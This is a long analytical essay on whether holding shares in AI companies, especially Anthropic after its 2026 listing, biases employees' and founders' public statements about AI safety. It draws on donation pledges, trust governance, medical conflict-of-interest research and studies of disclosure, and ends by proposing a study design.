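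This gives an employee with shares another reason not to speak. A post that investors ignore could still annoy an official who can hurt the company. Anthropic wrote that it expects to continue its political advocacy anyway. That is better evidence of sincerity than the passage on extinction, because the company has already suffered consequences for its political positions. Those positions may also win it customers and recruits, so their net effect on the company is unclear.

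### Who has promised what

The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to AsiaOne. In June, Fortune (2026) described the pledge as 80% of their wealth, which would be more for any founder with other assets. Daniela Amodei's pledge, at least, was not legally binding. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe".

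Anthropic itself plans to put 5% of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. With about 13.4 billion shares outstanding, that stake would be worth roughly $55 billion at the November 24 share price.

Anthropic matches employees' donations of equity. By one employee's account, it matched early employees' donations three to one, on up to half of their equity, and later employees' donations one to one, on up to a quarter. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Pre-IPO DAF Transfers* describes the same historical terms for early staff. According to AsiaOne, the match is now made in non-voting Class N shares. The current ratio and the number of employees taking part do not seem to be public.

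### Whether a pledge removes the conflict

If the 80% of their equity that the seven founders have pledged is worth $112 billion, they would keep $28 billion, or about $4 billion each if they hold equal amounts. A 1% fall in the share price would then cost each founder $40 million of their own money, about 90 times what it would cost the average employee, who may have pledged nothing.

Donors still care how much the donated part is worth. Someone who plans to spend $5 million on malaria nets wants it to become $10 million, and may find it easier to slant a statement to help children with malaria than to get a bigger house.

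Matching strengthens an employee's interest in the share price. Suppose an early employee with $10 million of equity donates half of it under the three-to-one terms. Anthropic adds $15 million, so the employee keeps $5 million and their charities are due $20 million. The total that depends on the share price rises from $10 million to $25 million. Even if the employee cares half as much about a dollar for charity as about a dollar of their own, their stake is equivalent to $15 million, up from $10 million before the pledge.

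How long this lasts depends on when the shares change hands and when somebody sells them.

| Stage | Donor gains personally from a higher price | Donor's causes gain from a higher price |
|---|---|---|
| No pledge | Yes, on everything | No |
| Pledged but not yet given | Yes, on the part they will keep, and on the rest if they change their mind | Yes |
| Given to a charity that keeps the shares | Only on the part they kept | Yes |
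| Charity has sold the shares | Only on the part they kept | No |

Many Anthropic employees will stay in the second row until the spring, regardless of their intentions, because the lock-up covers gifts as well as sales. After that, they can move to the last row quickly by giving shares to a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that can sell the shares at once and make grants the donor recommends. Joe Carlsmith, who gave the chance to donate money as one of his reasons for accepting equity, could do the same.

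A donor's interest in a higher share price doesn't necessarily outweigh their concern about safety. A donor who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone would be foolish to raise that chance slightly in exchange for more grants, and most such donors presumably know it. The prospect of a higher price is more likely to sway them in ambiguous cases, when they have to decide whether a worrying test result is worth mentioning and can think of many good uses for the money. Speakers who have pledged to donate should therefore disclose the stake and the pledge together, with the date by which they plan to sell.

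### Safety groups that may receive the money

Some of this money will probably go to organisations that evaluate AI companies, campaign about them or train people to work in them. AsiaOne reported an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the valuations of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. One percent of that, $370 million, would be about five times what METR raised in the six months to August.

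Critics fear that safety groups will become a source of reassurance for the companies whose staff fund them. They also expect the money to favour technical research like Anthropic's over political campaigns to stop or slow the companies. The second worry is easier to believe because it doesn't require the money to change anyone's views. Donors naturally fund work they find sensible, and people who chose to work at Anthropic tend to think that building advanced AI carefully is better than trying to prevent it. Groups that disagree will get less money, and the field as a whole will come to sound more like Anthropic.

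Influence can also begin before any money arrives. A group that hopes for gifts in the spring of 2027 has a reason to be polite about Anthropic this winter, when the public would have no donation to look up.

Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work formerly called Open Philanthropy, shows how hard it can be to trace the link between Anthropic's shares and safety grants. One of its founders, Dustin Moskovitz, invested early in Anthropic. A spokesperson told The New York Times that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved the stake into a nonprofit last year to avoid profiting personally, but did not name the nonprofit. The transfer settles the question of the couple's own gain, but not whether the money behind a particular safety grant depends on the value of Anthropic's shares.

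Refusing such donations, as METR does, is the cleanest rule. METR can do this because it has other donors, but a small group without them might have to close. Refusing the money would also turn away the employees who worry most about AI. A more workable rule for groups that don't evaluate Anthropic's models would be to sell donated shares on the day they arrive, publish the fraction of their income that comes from AI company staff, and keep that fraction small enough that they could survive losing it.

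### Trustees with no financial stake

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are supposed to avoid the problem by holding no stake in the company. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust has five seats, one of which was vacant at the time of the listing. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote.

The trust, whose trustees have no stake in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors. The general shareholder vote decides the other three seats, and a company owned by the co-founders holds 50.1% of that vote. The co-founders have the largest pledged stakes and also run Anthropic from day to day.

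Requiring trustees to have no financial stake is a stronger safeguard than a pledge, because a trustee then loses nothing when the share price falls. But the requirement doesn't apply to the directors the trustees elect, and the prospectus lists non-founder directors among the holders who could sell shares on the first day. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as letting the founders and employees, who do have a financial stake, together overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive a separate class of shares that votes on certain limited matters. He adds that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and a trustee with no stake can still lack the expertise to question a risk report.

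The donations could also give trustees a conflict of interest. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trustees are meant to have expertise in social enterprise, among other fields, so some may work for charities. A trustee whose charity hoped for large gifts from Anthropic's founders or staff would have a reason to want the share price to rise, despite owning no shares. Anthropic could address this by asking each trustee whether any organisation they work for has received or expects such gifts, and publishing the answers.

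## Whether equity biases safety commentary toward optimism or toward alarm

Some critics think AI company shareholders play down the dangers of AI to protect their stock, and others think shareholders exaggerate the dangers to raise its price. Each accusation could be true of some people and some statements. But if a critic treats both reassurance and warnings as proof of bias, no statement could count as evidence against the accusation. An accusation is useful only if the critic explains which statement makes the shareholder richer, and how.

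### The argument that shareholders play down danger

The argument for an optimistic bias assumes that bad safety findings cost a company money. A lab that finds a dangerous ability in a new model may have to delay the release, add expensive safeguards or answer to regulators, and investors who were counting on fast growth will pay less for the shares. The argument also assumes that the prospect of this loss affects what shareholders believe or say, whether or not they notice. If both assumptions hold, shareholders will reassure the public more often than the evidence justifies.

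Among the named equity holders, Greg Brockman best fits the view that equity biases safety commentary toward optimism. He has a stake of close to $30 billion and donated to the super PAC Leading the Future, though he may sincerely think that strict rules are a mistake.

The assumption that safety warnings cost shareholders money is sound for specific findings. For example, a test result showing that a model can help someone make a biological weapon could stop a release. The assumption is less convincing for general warnings about extinction. Anthropic put one in its prospectus and still raised about $91.6 billion, though nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without it.

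Shareholders have less financial reason to fear a disaster if they can sell before it happens. Suppose that rushing out a model raises a company's value by 3% now but creates a 10% chance of a 40% fall within two years, an expected loss of 4%. An employee with $5 million of stock who can sell next month gains $150,000. One who can't sell for two years has an expected loss of about $50,000. So former OpenAI staff who must wait for a listing to sell have a stronger financial reason to worry about slow-moving risks than Google staff who can sell their vested shares within weeks.

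Some of the largest shareholders regularly warn the public about AI, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that equity biases commentary toward optimism. Dario Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% or more. He also urged slower frontier development to allow for safety reviews, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Urges Slower Frontier AI as Adoption Outpaces Earnings Gains* (2026), which appeared four weeks before Anthropic's listing. A shareholder who cared only about the share price would probably have kept quiet so close to the listing.

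Anthropic's founders are much more reassuring about their own company than about AI. Hours before the shares began trading, Daniela Amodei stressed Anthropic's "safety-first" culture in a speech at the Nasdaq, Nolan reported. The optimism argument therefore explains the founders' statements about Anthropic better than their statements about AI.

### The argument that shareholders exaggerate danger

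On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means shaping an industry's rules to suit a company already in it. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups.

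He was answering Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and its head of policy, who had shared an essay, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. Clark wrote in it that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*).

Sacks's charge depends on rules costing large companies a smaller share of their revenue than small ones, which is often true. A rule that costs every developer $10 million a year would take 0.02% of revenue from a company with $50 billion in sales and 20% from a startup with $50 million. If the rule drives the startup out of the market, the large company's shareholders may gain on balance.

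Lawmakers can exempt small companies, and in the best-known case they did. The heaviest duties in California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so they fall on Anthropic and its closest rivals but not on most startups. Sacks could still argue that 50 different state laws would hurt startups even if each had an exemption, because startups would have to read them all. That is a reasonable complaint about state regulation, but it doesn't show that anyone at Anthropic wanted that result.

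Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Amodei published a rebuttal a week later stressing his agreement with Vice President JD Vance, and that the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company. These replies were about Anthropic's policies and didn't address whether its founders stood to gain from them.

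All of these men had financial interests worth asking about. Clark is one of the seven co-founders, and if they hold equal amounts, each one's stake was worth billions of dollars at the offer price. Sacks and Hoffman are venture capitalists, and startup investors often do better under light regulation. Sacks's post did not mention his own holdings. If Clark's stake were enough to dismiss his fear, any stake Sacks held in startups would be enough to dismiss his complaint.

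Another version of the alarm argument holds that warnings work as advertising, because investors will pay more for a company whose product seems powerful enough to end civilisation. But a company can advertise power without mentioning danger, for example by promising cures for diseases or showing customers a model that does a week of programming overnight. The argument therefore works only if a warning adds more value than that kind of promise, after subtracting the harm the warning does.

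Alarming commentary appears to harm the labs considerably. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the AI labs in September as "in full panic" because they thought the public disliked AI and hated data centers, even before Anthropic insiders went public with their latest warnings of extinction. Anthropic later told investors that its safety positions could provoke a political backlash. A company choosing a message purely for marketing would probably have chosen a different one.

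Fear of competitors is one kind of alarm that does serve shareholders well. Jacob Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its rivals, but he described what "sometimes feels like" excessive paranoia inside the company about OpenAI and China, which can help justify pushing ahead. Someone who believes that a worse company will build the technology anyway has a reason to keep working, releasing models and holding their shares. Critics who look for self-serving alarm at the labs would do better to examine this belief than the warnings about extinction.

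### What one remark is worth

Both arguments assume that a holder profits from a well-chosen statement. The profit is roughly the value of the stake times the percentage change the statement causes in the company's value. At Anthropic's closing price on November 24, a 0.01% change is worth about $110 million to all shareholders together, which would be a large effect for a post or an interview.

| Holder | Stake | Gain if a remark adds 0.01% | Gain if a decision adds 5% |
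|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Ho, formerly of OpenAI | $700,000 | $70 | $35,000 |
| An employee with a moderately large stake | $5 million | $500 | $250,000 |
| Average Anthropic employee at the offer price | $43.9 million | $4,390 | $2.2 million |
| A co-founder on the scale of Brockman | $25 billion | $2.5 million | $1.25 billion |

An OpenAI employee who receives the company's average stock pay of $1.5 million a year earns $500 in about 40 minutes of work. Hardly anyone earning that much would mislead the public about a danger to human life for $500. So direct profit from a comment can't explain much of what ordinary staff say about safety, whether optimistic or alarmed.

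Bias from equity is a more serious possibility for founders. A co-founder with a $25 billion stake who makes a hundred public remarks a year, each raising the stake's value by 0.01%, would gain about $250 million. But each remark would add only $2.5 million, and a chief executive whom the public catches lying can lose far more than that.

It is hard to tell from stock prices whether warnings raise or lower them. Suppose Anthropic's shares move by about 3% on a typical day for reasons unrelated to the general market. Detecting an average effect of size *d* would then take roughly (2 × 3% ÷ *d*)² separate warnings, which is 36 for a 1% effect, 3,600 for 0.1%, and 360,000 for 0.01%. Measuring the price in the minutes after a statement would reduce this noise, but many warnings come out over several days or repeat old ones. Researchers will probably only ever measure the largest effects.

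If equity biases ordinary employees, it must therefore do so in some way other than profit from a remark, and simple attachment may be one. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of students the same file on a traffic accident and made one the plaintiff and the other the defendant. They asked each student to predict what a judge had awarded, and paid a bonus for accuracy. When students learned their roles before reading the file, the plaintiffs' and defendants' predictions were about $18,600 apart. When they learned their roles afterward, the gap was about $6,900. The students could not influence the judge, and bias in their predictions only cost them money. Those who knew their roles first had read the evidence as people on one side. Lab employees nearly always read the evidence about their company's safety after they have taken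 a side, and their shares are one of several reasons they are on it.

Career incentives can also bias commentary toward optimism, even without equity. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed about 12,000 stock analysts at 600 brokerage firms between 1983 and 2000. Accurate analysts were more likely to move to a prestigious firm, but among equally accurate analysts, the optimistic ones did better. Accuracy mattered less and optimism mattered more for analysts covering companies that their own firm had helped to list. Safety researchers might similarly learn to favor optimism by watching who gets promoted.

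Decisions matter most, as the last column of the table shows. Few employees make a decision worth 5% of the company, but those who judge whether a model is ready for release might. Their equity deserves far more attention than that of the hundreds of colleagues who post about AI in their spare time.

### Claims that equity pushes in different directions

Safety commentary contains several kinds of claim, and a shareholder would benefit from exaggerating some of them and denying others.

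| Claim | Effect on a lab's shares if people believe it | What a holder would gain by saying |
|---|---|---|
| AI will soon be extremely powerful | Probably positive | That it will come sooner |
| AI could cause a catastrophe | Unclear, since it implies power but invites regulation and public anger | Unclear |
| This company's models are safe | Positive | That they are safer than tests show |
| Governments should regulate AI | Positive for rules that keep out rivals, negative for rules that halt releases | Yes to the former, no to the latter |

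The financial interest is clearest in claims about how powerful AI will become. Holders of shares in OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia or a technology fund all gain if investors expect AI to advance quickly, even if they would disagree about whether to regulate it and which lab is best. Yet listeners tend to check for a conflict of interest only when somebody talks about danger or safety, and treat predictions of rapid progress as plain technical forecasts.

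The most profitable set of beliefs for an Anthropic shareholder would be that AI is arriving fast, that it is dangerous in careless hands, and that Anthropic is careful. This is close to what the company says in public, but someone who joined Anthropic because the evidence had convinced them of these claims would say the same thing. The match between belief and interest is a reason to check each claim separately. Of the three, outsiders are best able to check the claim about carefulness, by comparing the company's reports with independent tests.

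People are easier to believe when they depart from the combination of claims that would be profitable for them. Joe Carlsmith said, as he joined Anthropic, that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. Neither the argument that equity biases people toward optimism nor the argument that it biases them toward alarm predicts this statement. It is unlikely to attract customers, and a regulator could use it against Anthropic.

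### Evidence from medicine

Researchers have studied financial ties in medicine for decades and found something like the optimistic bias. For *Conflict of Interest in the Debate over Calcium-Channel Antagonists* (1998), Stelfox and colleagues collected 70 articles from a debate over whether a class of blood pressure drugs was safe, sorted the authors into supporters, neutrals and critics, and asked them about their finances. They found that 96% of supporters had ties to companies that made the drugs, compared with 60% of neutral authors and 37% of critics. Only two of the articles had disclosed such ties.

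People often draw stronger conclusions from this famous study than it can support. Supporters were also more likely to have ties to any drug company, including companies that didn't make these drugs (100%, against 67% of neutrals and 43% of critics). If money from a particular maker had shaped opinions in its favor, money from its competitors should have had the opposite effect. The results fit at least as well with drug companies hiring doctors who already like drugs. The study could not determine whether the opinion or the money came first.

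*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, gathered 75 papers that had compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that a product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60 of 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 80 of 100 sponsored studies would.

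The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on standard measures of quality, and better at blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment). But their conclusions matched their own results less often, erring on the favorable side. Anyone reading an AI company's report on its own model might reasonably spend more time on the test results than on the opening summary.

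The evidence on safety itself is thin. Lundh and colleagues found only four papers comparing how sponsored and independent studies reported harms. The pooled ratio was 1.37, with a plausible range from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored studies might have reported harms much more favorably than independent ones or somewhat less favorably. This gap matters because the question in AI is mostly about harms.

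Much AI safety commentary is opinion, so research on medical opinion is the closer comparison. *Conflicts of interest in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) reviewed documents in which experts recommend treatments. The journal version, *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, pooled 21 studies and found that experts with financial ties were 1.26 times as likely as those without to recommend the product (range 1.09 to 1.44). The estimate for opinion pieces alone was about 2.6, but with a range from slightly below 1 to more than 7. The reviewers stressed that experts with and without ties may have differed in other ways. They also could not tell whether non-financial interests, such as friendships or a reputation for a certain view, had any effect.

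*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* later showed a similar pattern in 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the company's product in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. The figure was about 91% for trials with at least one industry author and 79% for trials with none. Industry authors are the nearest medical equivalent of lab employees who assess their own models. But companies run expensive trials mainly on drugs that have already done well, so bias probably doesn't explain all of the difference.

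Financial interests can also push commentary toward alarm. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* examined reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry reported favourable results, compared with one of the 23 that had no industry sponsor. All four reviews sponsored by competing industries reached unfavourable conclusions. The eight industry-sponsored reviews are a tiny sample, but they suggest that sponsors who gain from bad news tend to get it. Sacks accused Anthropic of producing bad news for its own gain.

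How much of this applies to AI is uncertain. A drug company can choose which trials to run and which to publish, while an employee posting online controls only their own words. The medical figures probably apply best to system cards and risk reports, which a company commissions, edits and releases, and less well to essays by former employees.

### Whether disclosure helps listeners

One remedy is to disclose the financial interest so the audience can adjust for it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, thought this would probably work if advisers and listeners were perfectly rational, but experiments suggest it works less well with real people.

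In the best-known experiment, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked students to guess the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students, who could study the jar up close, advised them. The average advice was about $16.50 when the experimenters paid advisers for accurate guesses. It rose to about $20 when they paid advisers more for high guesses without telling the guessers, and to about $24 when they told them.

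Cain and colleagues gave two explanations for the last increase. Advisers who expect listeners to discount their advice may exaggerate to make up for it, and advisers who have disclosed their interest may feel entitled to pursue it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Listeners adjusted too little, guessing about $17 when they didn't know about the payment and about $18 when they did.

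The effect on advisers has held up better than the effect on listeners. FORRT, a project that catalogues repeated experiments, records one direct replication of the 2011 paper, by Sah (2019), and counts it as successful. But Sah found little or no evidence that disclosure made listeners discount the advice more or make worse guesses. Other experimenters have found that disclosure makes advisers more honest when listeners can punish bad advice, or when listeners learn how the advice turned out and advisers have reputations to protect.

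AI safety commentators do have reputations, and people online punish them freely, but listeners rarely get quick feedback on whether the commentary was right. A listener can check advice about a jar of coins by counting them, whereas it may take decades to learn whether advice about extinction was any good. Most AI commentary is therefore closer to the original experiment than to the more encouraging ones.

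Disclosure seems to help most when people can avoid the conflict altogether. In three experiments by Sah and Loewenstein, advisers who could turn down a conflicting interest did so more often when they knew they would have to disclose it. This suggests that a disclosure rule would do more at Google, Meta and, after the spring, Anthropic, where staff can sell their vested shares, than at OpenAI, where they often can't.

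*The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports six experiments in which people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but could feel more pressure to follow it, because refusing meant letting the adviser down. A senator's aide might feel this pressure when meeting a friendly researcher in person, but someone reading the researcher's essay would not.

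Outsiders sometimes discount what people with a financial interest say. When an investment bank helps a company list its shares, the bank's analysts often recommend them. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) found that shares recommended by these analysts did worse than shares recommended by independent analysts, and that the market did not fully allow for the bias. *Are Small Investors Naive about Incentives?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007) found that large traders treated a "buy" as neutral news and a "hold" as a reason to sell, while small traders took the words literally. Officials and specialist reporters probably read a lab's reassurances the way large traders read a "buy". The wider public, like the small traders, may need someone to explain what such reassurances usually mean.

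### What surveys of lab staff can show

Little research measures the opinions of AI company staff directly, and the best recent example comes from one of the companies. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic employees and American adults mostly the same questions. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

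The gap appeared in other answers too. Over half of the staff thought AI could do at least 80% of their current job by 2030, compared with 5% of American workers. Sacher and colleagues also asked people who use AI at work how much time it saves on a task, and 59% of staff and 26% of other workers said at least 75%.

*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean-language summary, describes differences in how the two groups were surveyed. Anthropic polled its staff over four days in August and received 1,334 answers, from about a quarter of its present workforce. It did not weight them to match the whole staff. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an online panel and weighted their answers to match the population. Members of the public could also choose "don't know", which 12% to 21% did, depending on the question. The researchers excluded those people. Counting them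 would have lowered the 39% to between 31% and 34%. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September, the figure had risen from 39% to 44%.

None of this would close a gap of more than 50 points, but the gap has at least four possible causes, and the survey can't separate them.

Selection is the most obvious explanation for a link between holding equity and optimism about AI's abilities. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to apply to an AI company, and Nolan reported that Anthropic drew most of its early employees from the AI safety community. People who think AI is overrated would seldom take such a job, and those who did might soon leave or sell their shares. Staff would then hold stock because they were already optimistic, and the stock need not have changed anyone's mind.

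Inside knowledge could also explain the difference between the two groups, and staff may be right because they know more. They use the newest models all day and may see results months before the public does. The two groups gave similar answers about what AI can do now, which suggests that they disagree mainly about the speed of AI progress, the subject insiders would know most about.

Colleagues also influence one another, whether or not they own shares. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes the Washington Post as reporting that Amodei leads his workforce through essays, long internal memos and regular talks, which have "established a constellation of beliefs" at the company.

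Equity is the remaining possible explanation, and it would push in the same direction, since a forecast of rapid progress is good for the share price. The survey contains one hint against a strong effect. Among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. Unemployment is bad publicity for an AI company, so employees protecting their shares might instead have predicted that AI would take over their tasks without causing job losses.

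People don't have to work at a frontier lab to expect more from AI than the public does. Eileen Yam, who directs science research at the Pew Research Center, told Wiblin, an interviewer for 80,000 Hours, that Pew's surveys of American adults and AI experts found a "night and day" difference between a wary public and optimistic experts. Many of those experts worked at universities, though some university researchers consult for AI companies or own shares in them. The surveys can't show whether working at a frontier lab, or owning part of one, adds to experts' optimism.

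The 91% figure is also limited to how capable AI will be. It doesn't cover how likely a catastrophe is or whether Anthropic's models are safe, which are the claims people usually have in mind when they accuse shareholders of bias.

### A comparison that could isolate equity

The usual comparisons don't isolate the effect of equity because the groups also differ in other ways. A better study would compare people who are alike in everything except their equity stake.

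| Comparison | Similar beliefs before joining? | Same inside knowledge? | Same colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab staff and the public | No | No | No |
| Lab staff and university researchers | Partly | No | No |
| Staff hired just before and just after a jump in the share price | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| New staff whom the company randomly pays in stock or cash | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The jump in the share price is the most practical of these. Suppose two engineers join the same team a month apart, and each receives stock units worth $1 million. The first joins when a unit is worth $20 and gets 50,000 units. A funding round then lifts the price to $60, and the second gets about 16,700. At $83 a unit, the first grant is worth $4.15 million and the second about $1.4 million. The engineers do the same job, see the same test results and have the same colleagues, but the first holds three times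 as much stock because of an earlier start date.

Researchers could find many such pairs at companies whose value rose quickly, like OpenAI and Anthropic. They would have to keep the period around each funding round short, since a company's fame can change who applies. They would also need to know the employees' other wealth, because $4 million means less to someone who already has $20 million.

Then they would show everyone the same file of safety tests, telling half that the model came from their own company and half that it came from a rival, and ask each person to rate its safety from 0 to 100. If people rate their own company's model higher by the same amount whatever their stake, the cause is probably loyalty or the influence of colleagues. If the gap is larger among people with bigger stakes than among their teammates with smaller ones, equity is the likely cause. Separate questions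 about powerful AI, catastrophe and regulation would show whether equity shifts these opinions in different directions, as the two arguments about bias imply. Some questions should have answers that can be checked within six months, so that the researchers could tell well-informed staff from merely hopeful ones.

The study would need 300 employees in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4.6 points, if ratings typically vary by about 20 points from person to person. Anthropic's August survey had more respondents than that, though only some of them would have joined close to a funding round.

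Assigning the form of compensation at random would be a cleaner test, but it is harder to arrange. A company could use a lottery to give new evaluators either a grant of stock or an index fund of equal value. With 25 people in each group, however, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 16 points or more, and a bias half that size could still change a release decision.

Neither design would detect the influence of colleagues' shares, because that influence would also make employees with smaller grants too confident, and the two groups would look the same. Giving the same files to outside evaluators who hold no stake, such as those at METR, would be a rough check. Any gap between their assessments and those of the company's staff would combine the effects of equity, loyalty and company culture, but it would put an upper limit on the effect of equity.

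No AI company seems to have published its staff's opinions on safety broken down by how much stock they hold. An outside university would have to run such a study, because employees won't give frank answers about their employer to somebody who can see their names and pay. The company would need to supply stock grant records, with the employees' consent, and agree beforehand to publish the results whatever they were.
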